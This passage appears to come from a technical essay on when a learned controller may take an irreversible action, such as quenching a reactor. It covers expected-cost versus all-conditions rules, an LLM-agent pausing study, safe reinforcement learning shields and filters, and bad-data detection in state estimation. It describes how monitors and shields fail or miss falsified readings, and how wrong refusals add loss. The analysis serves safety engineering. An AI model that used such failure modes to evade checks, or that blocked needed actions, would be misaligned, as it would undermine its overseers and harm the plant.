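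The reactor differs from the lake because quenching cannot be undone either. In the last minute before the point of no return, new information has no value after either choice, so the quasi-option value is zero. The comparison is again between 1 and 50p, and the threshold falls back to 0.02. A controller may therefore be right to leave the valve shut at p = 0.1 with several minutes left and to open it at p = 0.03 in the last minute, which no single probability threshold would allow.

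Fisher and Hanemann also considered damage that becomes permanent only after a delay, and found that the prospect of learning could then strengthen or weaken the case for immediate action, depending on the details. For the reactor, the most important detail is how q rises from minute to minute. Engineers would have to estimate this from the heating rate and the speed of the quench, rather than rely on a general rule such as "if in doubt, wait".

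The balance also shifts if an option produces information. Raising the coolant flow for thirty seconds might show whether a batch is healthy or starting to run away, because a healthy batch should cool more readily. An operator can undo this step, so claim 3 requires considering it before the quench.

### All conditions or lowest expected cost

Some recent proposals for controlling AI systems do not weigh costs. Under Lavi's rule, an action may go ahead only if it meets every required condition. Otherwise the system defers it, passes it to someone else or asks for more information. Lavi contrasts this with a weighted score, which allows an action if its favourable signals add up to a high enough total. Suppose each of the five claims receives a score between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.2, with a pass mark of 0.8. An action with four perfect scores and a zero for authorisation would total 0.8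 and pass.

Lavi offers a proof that weighted scores cannot guarantee that every condition holds, but the result does not apply to every pass mark. If the pass mark in the example rises to 1, only an action with five perfect scores can pass, so the score gives the same answers as the all-conditions rule. Lavi acknowledges this exception and treats such a score as a set of hard conditions in another form. The paper leaves the choice of conditions to each field, and its worked case is the suspension of an online account.

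In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a language-model agent that pauses if it lacks a required input, cannot verify something it relies on or has no approval for a high-impact step. It then asks for the missing input, makes one limited check or requests approval. They tested the approach in 144 scenarios with seven model families. Runtime enforcement blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, and usability in the authorised scenarios was 75–92%.

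The best argument for requiring every condition to be met is that a strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, a large expected benefit does not compensate for a wrong estimate of the plant's state, because the benefit was calculated from that estimate. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are partly or wholly unknown. Under uncertainty, there may be little evidence for a figure such as p = 0.05, however carefully the controller uses it. Authorisation should not be measured on the same scale as a probability or a cost. Requiring every condition also makes the record clearer, because a reviewer can see which one failed.

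The best argument for expected cost is that blocking an action has consequences too. Suppose that in the reactor's last minute, one thermometer's reading implies a runaway probability of 0.5 if the thermometer works and 0.001 if it is faulty, and there is a 90% chance that it is faulty. Claim 1 fails, so an all-conditions rule blocks the quench. But the overall probability of a runaway is still 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.051, so leaving the valve shut has an expected cost of about 2.5 units, compared with 1 for opening it.

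Frequent wrong refusals would also increase the expected loss. If a guard on the valve stopped 8% of the quenches that were needed, which matches the shortfall in the best usability figure above, it would add almost 4 units to the expected loss from each real runaway. Lavi's alternatives (deferring, escalating and asking for information) all take time, which may not be available during a runaway.

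A plant can use both approaches if it applies them to different questions. It can use the five claims, the third of which already compares expected losses, to decide whether the learned controller may act on its own judgement. If the controller may not, the valve must still be either opened or left shut, and leaving it shut in the last minute is as irreversible as opening it. People therefore need to choose a default in advance by comparing the expected losses from wrongly opening the valve and wrongly leaving it shut. In the thermometer example, the default would be to quench, even though the case for letting the controller do so on its own judgement had failed.

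### Ordinary trips and human operators

One objection is that existing plants do not meet this standard either. A conventional trip makes no forecast and compares no alternatives, and an operator responding to an alarm is unlikely to know p or q. If plants accept irreversible actions from trips and operators, it may seem unfair to demand more of a learned controller.

For the trip, the usual reply is that engineers justified it in advance for a known condition. Suppose they set the reactor's trip at 120 °C. Their studies show that the cooling jacket cannot control the reaction above that temperature and that a quench works up to 135 °C. These findings support claims 2 and 3. The valve opens within five seconds, during which the batch can warm by at most 5 °C, so the quench still arrives in time and claim 4 holds. Tests of the thermometers support claim 1, and the company's approval of the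 setting supports claim 5. Engineers can record this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

This is a good reply, but it covers only the conditions that the engineers studied. A contaminated batch might run away at 110 °C, before the trip can respond, and a drifting thermometer might cause the trip to quench a healthy batch. The trip's justification depends on neither happening. But its trigger is a single measured number, so engineers can list most of the assumptions and test them one by one.

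A learned controller may respond to any combination of its inputs, and its fitted parameters implicitly set the boundary between quenching and waiting. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where there are no training data, this boundary may depend entirely on the model's assumptions. Distance from the boundary is then a poor guide to how much confidence the decision deserves. Engineers who do not know what condition triggers the action cannot argue that the condition justifies it.

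Engineers could let the controller quench only in a region they have studied, for example between 110 and 120 °C when the coolant pump has stopped. They could then argue much of the case for quenching in that region in advance, as they do for a trip. But a learned controller contributes less in a smaller and simpler region, because a fixed rule could cover it almost as well.

The reply works less well for operators. Written procedures provide an argument in advance for foreseen emergencies, but operators also improvise. Companies tolerate this partly because an operator can answer for the decision afterwards, which is consistent with Li's argument about accountability. This accountability helps support claim 5 but does not show that the vessel was overheating. Operators may have evidence that the controller lacks, such as an unusual noise from a pump, but they can also misread the situation.

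The objection is partly right on this point. A company that asks for evidence on all five claims before it trusts a learned controller should ask for the same evidence about the operator who would otherwise decide, and should also ask whether the operator has time to do so. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that handing doubtful cases to a person works when the time scale is long enough, but that at the scale of milliseconds only automatic devices similar to a train's dead man's switch can help. In the reactor, a minute may be enough for an operator to compare the thermometers and test the cooling, but with five seconds left, the decision has to come from a rule that somebody justified beforehand.

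## Safe reinforcement learning: cost limits in training and blocked actions at run time

Safe reinforcement learning is one way to set such a rule in advance. Developers can limit the average harm a controller causes during training, or they can add a component that checks each action before it reaches the plant. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups the methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Soft limits carry no formal guarantee, while probabilistic methods make unsafe actions unlikely. Provably safe methods exclude unsafe actions during both training and operation, provided that a model of the plant covers everything relevant to safety.

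### Cost limits in training

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second running total, the cost, and keeps its expected value at or below a limit d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

The designers decide what counts as a cost. DeepThermal, the power-station system described earlier, treats breaches of its safety limits as costs. In the quench example, suppose each needless quench, meaning one that ruins a batch that was not running away, has a cost of 1. A limit of d = 0.01 then allows one needless quench per hundred batches.

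A common way to solve this problem is to put a price, λ, on each unit of cost. The price turns the two aims into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy π as usual, but with the reward r − λc in place of r. The second adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here η is a step size. Suppose λ is 2, η is 10 and the latest policy causes 0.03 needless quenches per batch. That is 0.02 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 to 2.2, which pushes the next policy toward leaving the valve shut. If the rate later drops to 0.005, λ falls by 0.05. When training goes well, λ settles near the value at which the policy just meets the limit.

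Unlike the fixed penalties discussed earlier, this lets designers state a tolerable rate without having to guess the penalty that would produce it. The method also needs no model of the plant, because the controller learns about the costs from experience. Krasowski and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the controller can break its limits during training, especially at the start. They recommend such methods for settings where an unsafe action does no major damage.

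The limit also applies only to the average. At 1,000 batches a year, d = 0.01 allows ten needless quenches. If 50 of those batches use raw material from a second supplier, the controller could needlessly quench ten of them and none of the other 950. It would meet the limit but ruin one in five of the batches made with that supplier's material. The fifth needless quench of the year is as much a mistake as the eleventh, so the company cannot defend it by pointing out that the limit allows ten.

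A tighter limit does not solve this. The controller can't be certain which quenches are needless, so a high λ discourages necessary ones too, just as a fixed penalty does. With λ = 4, opening the valve in the last minute counts as a loss of 1 + 4(1 − p) units, which raises the threshold for quenching from p = 0.02 to about 0.093. At p = 0.09, the controller would therefore leave the valve shut and accept an expected loss of 4.5 units to avoid a loss of 1. A limit of zero would be worse still, because a controller with imperfect readings would have to stop quenching altogether to meet it.

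The company could add a second limit, on burst vessels, to counteract the first. That limit would also apply to an average, and training could enforce it only if the simulator produced runaways at a realistic rate.

Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) rejected cost limits when they designed *BALLAST*, a learned network defence for industrial plants. They argue that a limit met only on average is of little use when a single excursion can damage equipment. They did not test their controller against one with a cost limit, but the quench calculation supports their argument.

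### How a shield checks an action

A shield checks every action separately. Krasowski and colleagues describe the general procedure, which takes five steps for the reactor:

1. Engineers define the safe states, for example all those with a pressure below 10 bar.
2. The controller proposes an action. From the current state, the model computes every state that could follow, allowing for the worst disturbances it covers.
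3. The shield checks that all of these states are safe.
4. It also checks that each of them leaves at least one action that keeps the plant safe, and so on to the end of the batch.
5. If the action passes, it goes to the plant. If not, the shield blocks it and the plant receives a fallback action.

The fourth step matters most in a runaway. A reactor at 9 bar meets the limit, but the reaction may already be too fast for any action to keep the pressure below it. If every approved action leaves another approved action to follow it, a plant that starts in a verified state can stay safe throughout. The shield may block some safe actions because step 2 overestimates what could happen, but it should never allow an unsafe one if the model covers everything the plant can do.

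Checking every possible future is practical only for small problems. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues built one of the earliest shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the pressure never exceeds 10 bar". Their controller ranked its possible actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked one that satisfied the rules. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of building such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states. A reactor's temperature and pressure vary continuously, so engineers need methods that don't check every possible future. The two most prominent are control barrier functions and predictive safety filters.

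### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how much safety margin remains. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use a version for controllers that act in steps. If x is the present state and x′ the next one, an action must satisfy

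h(x′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x)

where κ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. In other words, one step may use up at most a fraction κ of the remaining margin. The continuous version, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), has the same effect: h may fall quickly far from the edge but not at all when it reaches zero.

Suppose κ is 0.25 and the reactor's margin is h = 10 − P, where P is the pressure in bar. At 8 bar the margin is 2, so the next reading may be at most 8.5 bar. At 9.6 bar the margin is 0.4, so the next reading may be at most 9.7 bar.

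This choice of h is too simple, because if the pressure is 9.6 bar during a runaway, there may be no action that limits the rise to 0.1 bar. The margin has to account for harm that can no longer be prevented. To shield a simulated vehicle, Stolz and colleagues subtract the braking distance from the distance to an obstacle. For the reactor, engineers would subtract the pressure rise that can still occur after the valve opens. If that rise is 1.5 bar, the margin becomes 8.5 − P, which reaches zero at 8.5 bar instead of 10 bar. Finding a good h is the hard part of the method and requires much the same knowledge of the reaction as setting a trip.

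### Predictive safety filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the plant safe and brings it to a terminal set, a group of states in which a known, simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. Among such sequences, the filter chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the action the learned controller proposed.

If the filter finds a plan, it carries out the first action and stores the rest. If it finds none, it follows the plan stored at the previous step until the plant reaches the terminal set or the search succeeds again. The filter therefore always has an emergency response available, because it computed one before allowing the last action. For the reactor, the terminal set could include the state in which the vessel is full of quench liquid and the reaction has stopped.

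### Masking, replacing and projecting

Shields also differ in how they handle an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three approaches, each of which has a different problem when applied to a quench valve.

| Approach | What reaches the plant | Difficulty with the quench |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | An action that the controller chose from a list of verified ones | The shield must verify enough actions in time to leave a real choice |
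| Replacing | A fixed fallback, or a verified action drawn at random | Keeping the valve shut may be a dangerous fallback, and a random draw may open it |
| Projecting | The verified action numerically closest to the proposal | A valve opened by 5% is numerically close to a shut one but still lets liquid into the batch |

A shield that replaces unsafe actions with randomly chosen verified ones could ruin a healthy batch. A quench is a verified action even when the batch is healthy, because it keeps the pressure down. If the controller proposes an unsafe change to the coolant flow, the shield might therefore replace it with a quench.

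Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, using five learning algorithms. All kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is one of the simplest to build, and adding a penalty for each blocked action improved training. Neither task involves an irreversible action, so the results don't show which approach is best for a quench.

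The evidence from industrial settings was limited when they wrote. Of the 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning they found, six were about power systems, and all six used simulators.

### A real engine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained their controller on a working engine at RWTH Aachen University. The engine had a single half-litre cylinder and ran in a mode in which the fuel mixture ignites by itself under compression. This mode is efficient but hard to control because hot gas left over from one combustion cycle affects the next. Pressure that rises too fast can damage the engine. For every cycle, the controller set the valve timing and the injection times for gasoline and ethanol, and a safety monitor checked these settings before the engine received them.

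The safe range was unknown, so the team measured it over 68,000 cycles. A separate program started from safe settings and moved outwards in fixed directions until the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. It recorded the distance as a limit and refined it with each further violation, keeping separate limits for different conditions in the previous cycle. During training, the monitor compared the controller's proposed settings with the limits in the nearest directions. If the settings were too far out, the monitor pulled them back towards the starting point and the controller received a penalty. A small tolerance let the controller encounter minor violations itself.

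The controller gradually learned to stay within the limits. For one load setting and combustion condition, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the controller's proposals early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. Training converged after about two hours, including pauses.

In a test, the learned controller exceeded the limit on pressure rise, 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, in 19 cycles. A reference controller, a neural network fitted to measurements of the engine, exceeded it in 330 cycles and by a larger margin on average, but followed the required load slightly better, with a typical error of 0.107 bar compared with 0.137. The test does not isolate the effect of the monitor, because the learned controller's reward also penalised rapid pressure rises, while the reference controller had no way to take the limit into account.

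Bedei and colleagues then retrained the controller to use more ethanol. This took it outside the range they had measured, where the monitor could not protect against violations, so they switched the monitor off and relied on smaller exploratory steps. Violations in the test runs fell from 159 at the start to 64 halfway through and 4 at the end. The 159 violations at the start are far more than the 19 in the earlier test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

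The study is good evidence that a shield can make learning on real equipment practical when small violations do no lasting harm. It is weaker evidence for irreversible actions, because the team's measuring program found each limit by crossing it, often more than once. Engineers can't burst vessels to find the temperature at which a quench fails, so they would have to rely on laboratory tests and calculations.

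### A shield built on a digital twin

BALLAST keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's controllers so that an attacker's map of the network soon goes out of date. A change at the wrong moment can delay a command and leave a valve in the wrong position for half a second, so Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues put a shield between the network and the learned agent that decides when and how to change the addresses.

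The shield uses a digital twin, a model of the plant kept up to date with live sensor data. The twin is a neural network trained on five days of normal records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Before each change, it forecasts two tank levels and the water's acidity over the next ten seconds. The shield then widens the forecast by two margins: the error that the twin exceeded in only 1% of its forecasts on other data, and 20% of the distance from the middle of the safe range to its edge. If the widened forecast leaves the safe range, the shield blocks the change and the fallback keeps the old addresses for another interval.

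In 50 simulated runs of 30 minutes each, BALLAST caused no safety violations. A similar learned defence without a twin caused five, and BALLAST caused eight when its shield was removed. The shield blocked about 10% of the proposed changes, which weakened the defence slightly. With the shield, 14.8% of an attacker's probes found a live address, compared with 12.4% for the defence without a twin.

The removal test is the best evidence that the shield prevented violations, but 50 runs are too few to show that the violation rate is low. The team calculates that the true rate could be as high as 5.8% per run, which would mean nearly three violations a day in continuous operation. The difference between zero and five violations also narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). All the tests used an emulated network and a simulated plant, with no industrial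 hardware.

How much the forecast contributes is also unclear. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues did not test a simpler shield that blocks changes whenever the plant is close to a limit. They acknowledge that such a shield might do nearly as well, because the disturbance lasts for milliseconds and the tanks take minutes to respond. A fixed threshold would also be much easier to assure than a neural network.

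BALLAST's shield can safely block a change because the plant keeps using addresses that already work, and the only loss is a missed chance to confuse an attacker. Shielding is harder for a reactor that is heating up, because keeping its current settings is not a safe fallback.

### The quench valve behind a shield

Suppose the company gives the reactor a shield whose only rule is that the pressure must stay below 10 bar. The figures are again illustrative. The pressure is 7 bar, and the probability of a runaway is 0.001. The model forecasts a peak of at most 7.5 bar after a quench, and at most 9 bar if the valve stays shut for another minute. A quench would still be possible after that minute.

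Both actions meet the pressure limit, so the shield allows either one and provides no basis for choosing between them. If the controller proposes a quench, the pressure stays below the limit as intended, but the company loses a batch worth 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.05. Adding a rule against ruined batches would not help, because it would turn the shield into the reversibility filter described earlier, which also blocks necessary quenches.

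A pressure rule can also block a necessary quench. Suppose the raw material is contaminated and a runaway has begun. The model forecasts a brief peak of 10.2 bar if the batch is quenched, because some of the quench liquid will boil when it reaches the hot batch. It forecasts only 9.8 bar if the valve stays shut, because it does not account for contamination. The controller correctly proposes a quench, but the shield blocks it and keeps the valve shut. The runaway then bursts the vessel, which could have withstood 10.2 bar. Krasowski and colleagues require the replacement action to be verified, but that would not have prevented this accident, because keeping the valve shut had been verified using the model's incorrect forecast.

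A predictive filter handles the emergency better if its backup plan includes the quench. Suppose the filter checks the batch every ten seconds and the batch can warm by at most 1 °C per second. As in the earlier trip example, the valve takes five seconds to open and a quench works up to 135 °C. If the filter leaves the valve shut at one check, the quench can't take effect for another 15 seconds, and the batch may warm by 15 °C in that time. The filter can therefore leave the valve shut only if the batch is at or below 120 °C, which is also where the engineers set the trip.

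The filter has an advantage over the trip because the filter's threshold can change. If the coolant pump stops and the model's upper limit on warming rises to 2 °C per second, the batch may warm by 30 °C before a quench takes effect, so the threshold falls to 105 °C and the filter opens the valve earlier than the trip would.

This arrangement gives the emergency decision to the filter, which follows a rule that engineers can examine in advance. But the rule is based on the fastest the batch could warm rather than its probable rate. If only one pump failure in 100 leads to a runaway, opening the valve at 105 °C means losing 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The company may accept that loss for protection against the worst case. The filter also leaves the original problem unsolved, because the learned controller can still quench a healthy batch at 90 °C.

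### Whether a proof applies to the plant

Every guarantee in this section is a statement about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out when such a guarantee carries over to a real system:

(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the plant satisfies the guarantee)

If an assumption fails, the plant may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

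Li and colleagues looked for these assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of systems that combine software with physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and safety was the most common kind of guarantee. They tagged each assumption by subject, some with more than one tag, for a total of 637 tags in four categories. The examples in the table are for the reactor's predictive filter and are not from the survey.

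| Category | Share of tags | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations for heat release fit this reaction |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The raw material contains no contaminants |
| Physical | 18.7% | The valve opens within five seconds |
| Interface and estimation (sensing and perception) | 8.5% | The thermometers are accurate to within 1 °C |

The low figure for sensing may understate how many proofs depend on it, because the survey counts only the assumptions that its team could identify in each paper. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. In the filter example, if the thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the filter may leave the valve shut at a true temperature of 124 °C, and the quench may take effect only at 139 °C, when it no longer works. The proof is correct but doesn't apply to a reactor with that thermometer.

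The safety guarantee in Li and colleagues' paper holds only if no more than a certain number of measurements are missing from any sequence of a given length. Plant staff can monitor a condition like this and stop relying on the guarantee when the condition is not met.

The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting conditions. The reactor's filter has this weakness. If an operator first switches it on when the batch is at 125 °C, the filter has no stored plan from an earlier step and may be unable to find a new one.

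### Shields that go out of date

A shield's assumptions can become false as the plant changes. Stolz and colleagues tested the effect of such changes with their simulated vehicle, which had to reach a goal without hitting any of ten circular obstacles. The shield subtracts the braking distance, mv²/(2F), from the distance to each obstacle, where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. They trained controllers with m = 1 and F = 2, which gives a braking distance of 1 at a speed of 2. If worn brakes reduce F to 0.5, the true braking distance at that speed is 4, but a shield that still uses the old value will keep only a quarter of the necessary distance.

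The researchers varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran five trained controllers 100 times with each setting. With the original shield, the vehicles crashed mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. The collisions stopped when the researchers gave the shield the correct values. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in many of the settings. In this experiment, safety depended on keeping the shield up to date rather than on the controller, and correcting a few parameters is far easier than retraining a neural network.

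The repair was easy partly because the software could read the new mass and braking force directly from the simulation. In a plant, someone first has to notice that a component has changed and then measure by how much. This is especially difficult for a quench valve because it hardly ever moves, so only a test would reveal that it has become slow. If the valve now takes 12 seconds to open instead of five, a filter that still waits up to 120 °C may not get liquid into the batch until 142 °C.

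BALLAST's results show a more gradual decline. To imitate wear, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues changed the pump and valve characteristics in the digital twin but not in the simulated plant. A 5% error in pump efficiency caused no violations in 50 runs, and a 10% error caused one. A 15% error in valve friction caused three. A combination of faults caused five, as many as occurred with the defence without a twin. The team estimates that beyond a drift of about 15%, the shield both blocks safe changes and passes unsafe ones, and the twin needs retraining.

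Engineers could allow for wear from the start by assuming that the valve takes 12 seconds. The filter's threshold would then drop from 120 °C to 113 °C, and the quench would arrive in time even with a slow valve. However, the lower threshold would ruin more batches while the valve is still in good condition. Stolz and colleagues argue more generally that margins wide enough to cover large changes make a shield too conservative, so a shield needs updates as well as margins.

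### Support for the five claims

A shield supports claim 2, that the forecasts with and without the action are sound, more than it supports the other claims. It can show that the pressure will stay below 10 bar after a quench in every case the model allows. This covers only part of the claim, because the decision also depends on the probability of a runaway if the valve stays shut, which a worst-case calculation does not provide.

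A predictive filter can provide evidence on claim 3, that no reversible alternative is better. If it finds a plan that keeps the valve shut for now and still allows a quench later, waiting is possible. The earlier comparison of waiting with quenching depended on q, the share of real runaways in which a late quench fails. A verified backup plan makes q zero for the next step, as long as the assumptions hold. If p = 0.05 and readings within that step will show whether the runaway is real, waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 units, while quenching now costs 1. The filter's evidence therefore counts against an early quench, and a company could use it to block one that the controller proposes. An ordinary shield does not compare these costs, so someone would have to add that comparison.

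Support for claim 4, that the case still holds when the command takes effect, depends on the equipment between the shield and the plant. A shield repeats its check at every step, and BALLAST blocks any change with a predicted installation time of more than 50 milliseconds. But Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite measurements of six commercial network switches, which found that three could confirm a change before it took effect, one of them by up to 400 milliseconds. A shield that relied on those confirmations would misidentify the command in force.

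Claim 5, on authorisation, needs a decision by people, but the method affects what they can approve. A manager who signs off a limit of 0.01 needless quenches per batch has approved a rate of mistakes. Signing off the filter's backup plan is much closer to what the claim requires, because the manager is approving a quench under stated conditions.

Neither cost limits nor shields support claim 1, that the plant is in the reported state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the full state to within a known precision, and the filter's calculation likewise starts from whatever temperature the thermometer shows.

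## Checks on the estimated state of the plant

Operators can test a plant's readings if they have more measurements than are needed to estimate its state. State estimation combines the measurements with a model to compute the plant's most likely condition. The residuals, the differences between the readings and the values the estimate predicts, show how consistent the readings are with each other.

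### Weighted least squares

Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought state estimation to power grids in 1970. A grid's control centre receives voltage and power flow readings from many places. Most of the readings are slightly noisy and a few are wrong. The control centre uses them to estimate the grid's state, which is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every junction. These voltages determine every flow in the network, so each flow reading is indirect evidence about them.

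The measurement model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state values, H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is the measurement error. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and known standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The estimate x̂ is the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (reading i − value predicted for reading i)² / σᵢ²

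Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate instruments more weight. If R is the matrix with the error variances on its diagonal, the solution is

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

Power flows depend nonlinearly on voltages, so grid software linearizes the relation around its current estimate, solves for a new one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

The check on the data has two stages, which *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes for power grids. The first uses J(x̂), the sum of squared residuals at the best estimate. If the model is right and the errors are as assumed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n is the number of estimated state variables. A value above the chosen limit means that at least one reading is probably bad. When m = n, the estimate fits every reading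 exactly and J is always zero, so the test can't detect bad readings in a plant without spare measurements.

The second stage looks for the bad reading. A faulty instrument pulls the estimate towards itself, which makes its own residual look smaller than its error. To correct for this, engineers divide each residual by its expected standard deviation, the square root of the matching diagonal entry of

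Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

If the largest normalised residual exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software treats the corresponding reading as suspect. According to *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020), it can then drop the reading or subtract its estimated error. If it drops the reading, it repeats the whole procedure until no residual exceeds the threshold.

### Two thermometers that disagree

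Suppose two thermometers in the batch reactor, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, read 92 and 98 °C. The only unknown is the batch temperature, and its estimate is the average, 95 °C. The residuals are −3 and +3, so J = 9 + 9 = 18. With one degree of freedom, J exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the data are good, so the check rejects these readings.

The test cannot show which thermometer is faulty, however, because both normalised residuals have a size of 4.2. A third measurement would help identify the faulty one. Suppose pressure in this vessel rises with temperature, and the pressure gauge implies a temperature of 92.4 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. J is then 20.5, against a limit of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, and the thermometer reading 98 °C has the largest normalised residual, 4.5. Removing that reading gives an estimate of 92.1 °C and reduces J to 0.05.

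The 5% limit is the rate of false alarms per check, so a plant that checked its data every ten seconds would have about 432 false alarms a day if the checks were independent. Engineers can choose a stricter limit, but the check will then miss more real faults. *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024) gives the distribution needed to calculate how many. With bad data, J follows a non-central chi-square distribution, which shifts upwards as the errors grow. The table applies this distribution to the two thermometers when one has a constant error.

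| Error in one thermometer | Chance of detection, 5% limit | Chance of detection, 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (432 false alarms a day) | 0.01% (about one a day) |
| 2 °C | 29% | 0.7% |
| 4 °C | 81% | 14% |
| 6 °C | 99% | 64% |

A limit that operators could tolerate would therefore miss a 4 °C error in most individual checks. In the earlier filter example, an error of that size made the quench arrive too late.

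### Errors that leave no residual

Now suppose both thermometers share a fault and read 98.0 and 98.2 °C when the true temperature is 92 °C. The estimate is 98.1 °C, the residuals are −0.1 and +0.1 °C, and J is 0.02. The data pass the check, although the estimate is 6.1 °C too high.

For two equally accurate thermometers, J equals half the squared difference between the readings, so an error common to both cancels out. In larger systems too, if an error changes the readings just as a real change in the state would, the estimator fits a false state to them, and the residuals stay small however large the error is.

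Checking the readings against one another and against the model misses errors that leave them all in agreement. A technician may have calibrated both thermometers against the same faulty reference. The model may be wrong, for example if the stirrer has stopped and both thermometers are in the same hot layer, but the model still treats the batch as well mixed. Someone may also have deliberately falsified the readings so that they agree. A stricter threshold does not catch these errors, because there is no disagreement to detect.

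More thermometers of the same kind would not help if they had the same fault. An instrument that works on a different principle might help, but the procedure for removing bad data can discard the correct reading, as the last row of the table shows for the pressure gauge. The true temperature is 92 °C throughout the table.

| Thermometers | Gauge | First estimate | J (5% limit) | What the procedure does |
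|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 and 98 | None | 95.0 | 18 (3.84) | Rejects the data but cannot locate the fault |
| 98.0 and 98.2 | None | 98.1 | 0.02 (3.84) | Accepts a false temperature |
| 92 and 98 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 20.5 (5.99) | Removes the faulty thermometer and settles on 92.1 |
| 98.0 and 98.2 | 92 | 97.0 | 13.6 (5.99) | Removes the gauge and settles on 98.1 |

In the last case, the chi-square test correctly raises an alarm. The gauge has the largest normalised residual, 3.7, because its reading conflicts with those of two thermometers that match each other. The procedure therefore drops the only correct instrument, and the remaining readings pass with J = 0.02. *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) proves that the largest-residual test picks out the same reading as an optimisation that allows for a single outlier, which supports using the test when one reading is bad.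 The paper describes the connection as unclear when several readings are bad, which is always the case with a shared fault.

Automatically removing suspect data can clear a correct alarm and give false assurance. For an irreversible action, it is therefore safer to treat the first alarm as the result of the check and let a person or a prepared rule decide what to do about the disagreement.

### Checks over time

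A static estimate uses only the latest set of readings. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification* points out that it therefore cannot track how the state changes, and combines it with a Kalman filter, which can. The basic filter repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the next state from its last estimate and a model of the plant, and calculates the variance P of that prediction.
2. It subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. The difference, ν, is the prediction error, and if the model is right its variance is P plus the variance R of the instrument.
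3. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the prediction error.

Suppose the filter receives a reading every ten seconds and predicts that the batch will stay at 92 °C, with P = 0.25 and R = 1. If a shared fault suddenly makes the thermometers read 98 °C, the squared prediction error divided by its variance is 36/1.25 = 28.8, far above the threshold of 3.84. Comparing the thermometers with each other missed this jump, but the filter detects it because it also compares the readings with a prediction based on earlier ones.

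A slow drift is harder to detect. If the shared error grows by 0.3 °C a minute, or 0.05 °C per reading, the estimate follows it upwards. With K = 0.2, the average prediction error settles at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 °C, which raises the chance of an alarm at each reading only from 5% to 5.6%. After 20 minutes the thermometers are wrong by 6 °C, and the estimate by nearly as much.

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small errors that keep pointing the same way. After each reading, it updates a total:

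C ← max(0, C + ν/√(P + R) − k)

The slack k stops ordinary noise from building up, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit. With k = 0.1 and a limit of 15, a standard approximation gives about 100 readings, or roughly 17 minutes, before the alarm detects this drift. By then the error is about 5 °C. On good data, the same settings produce a false alarm about every three hours. Raising the limit to 20 increases that interval to nearly nine hours, but detection then takes about 23 minutes, and the error reaches 7 °C.

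A check against the model's predictions can't by itself distinguish a runaway from a faulty thermometer. A runaway heats the batch faster than the model predicts, so it produces the same positive prediction errors, even though the model is wrong and the readings are right. A controller that discards readings far from its prediction might therefore discard the first evidence of a runaway. It can help to compare the thermometers with each other as well, since healthy ones rise together in a runaway but usually diverge when one fails. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the cause could still be a runaway or a shared fault.

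### Learned detectors on a water-treatment testbed

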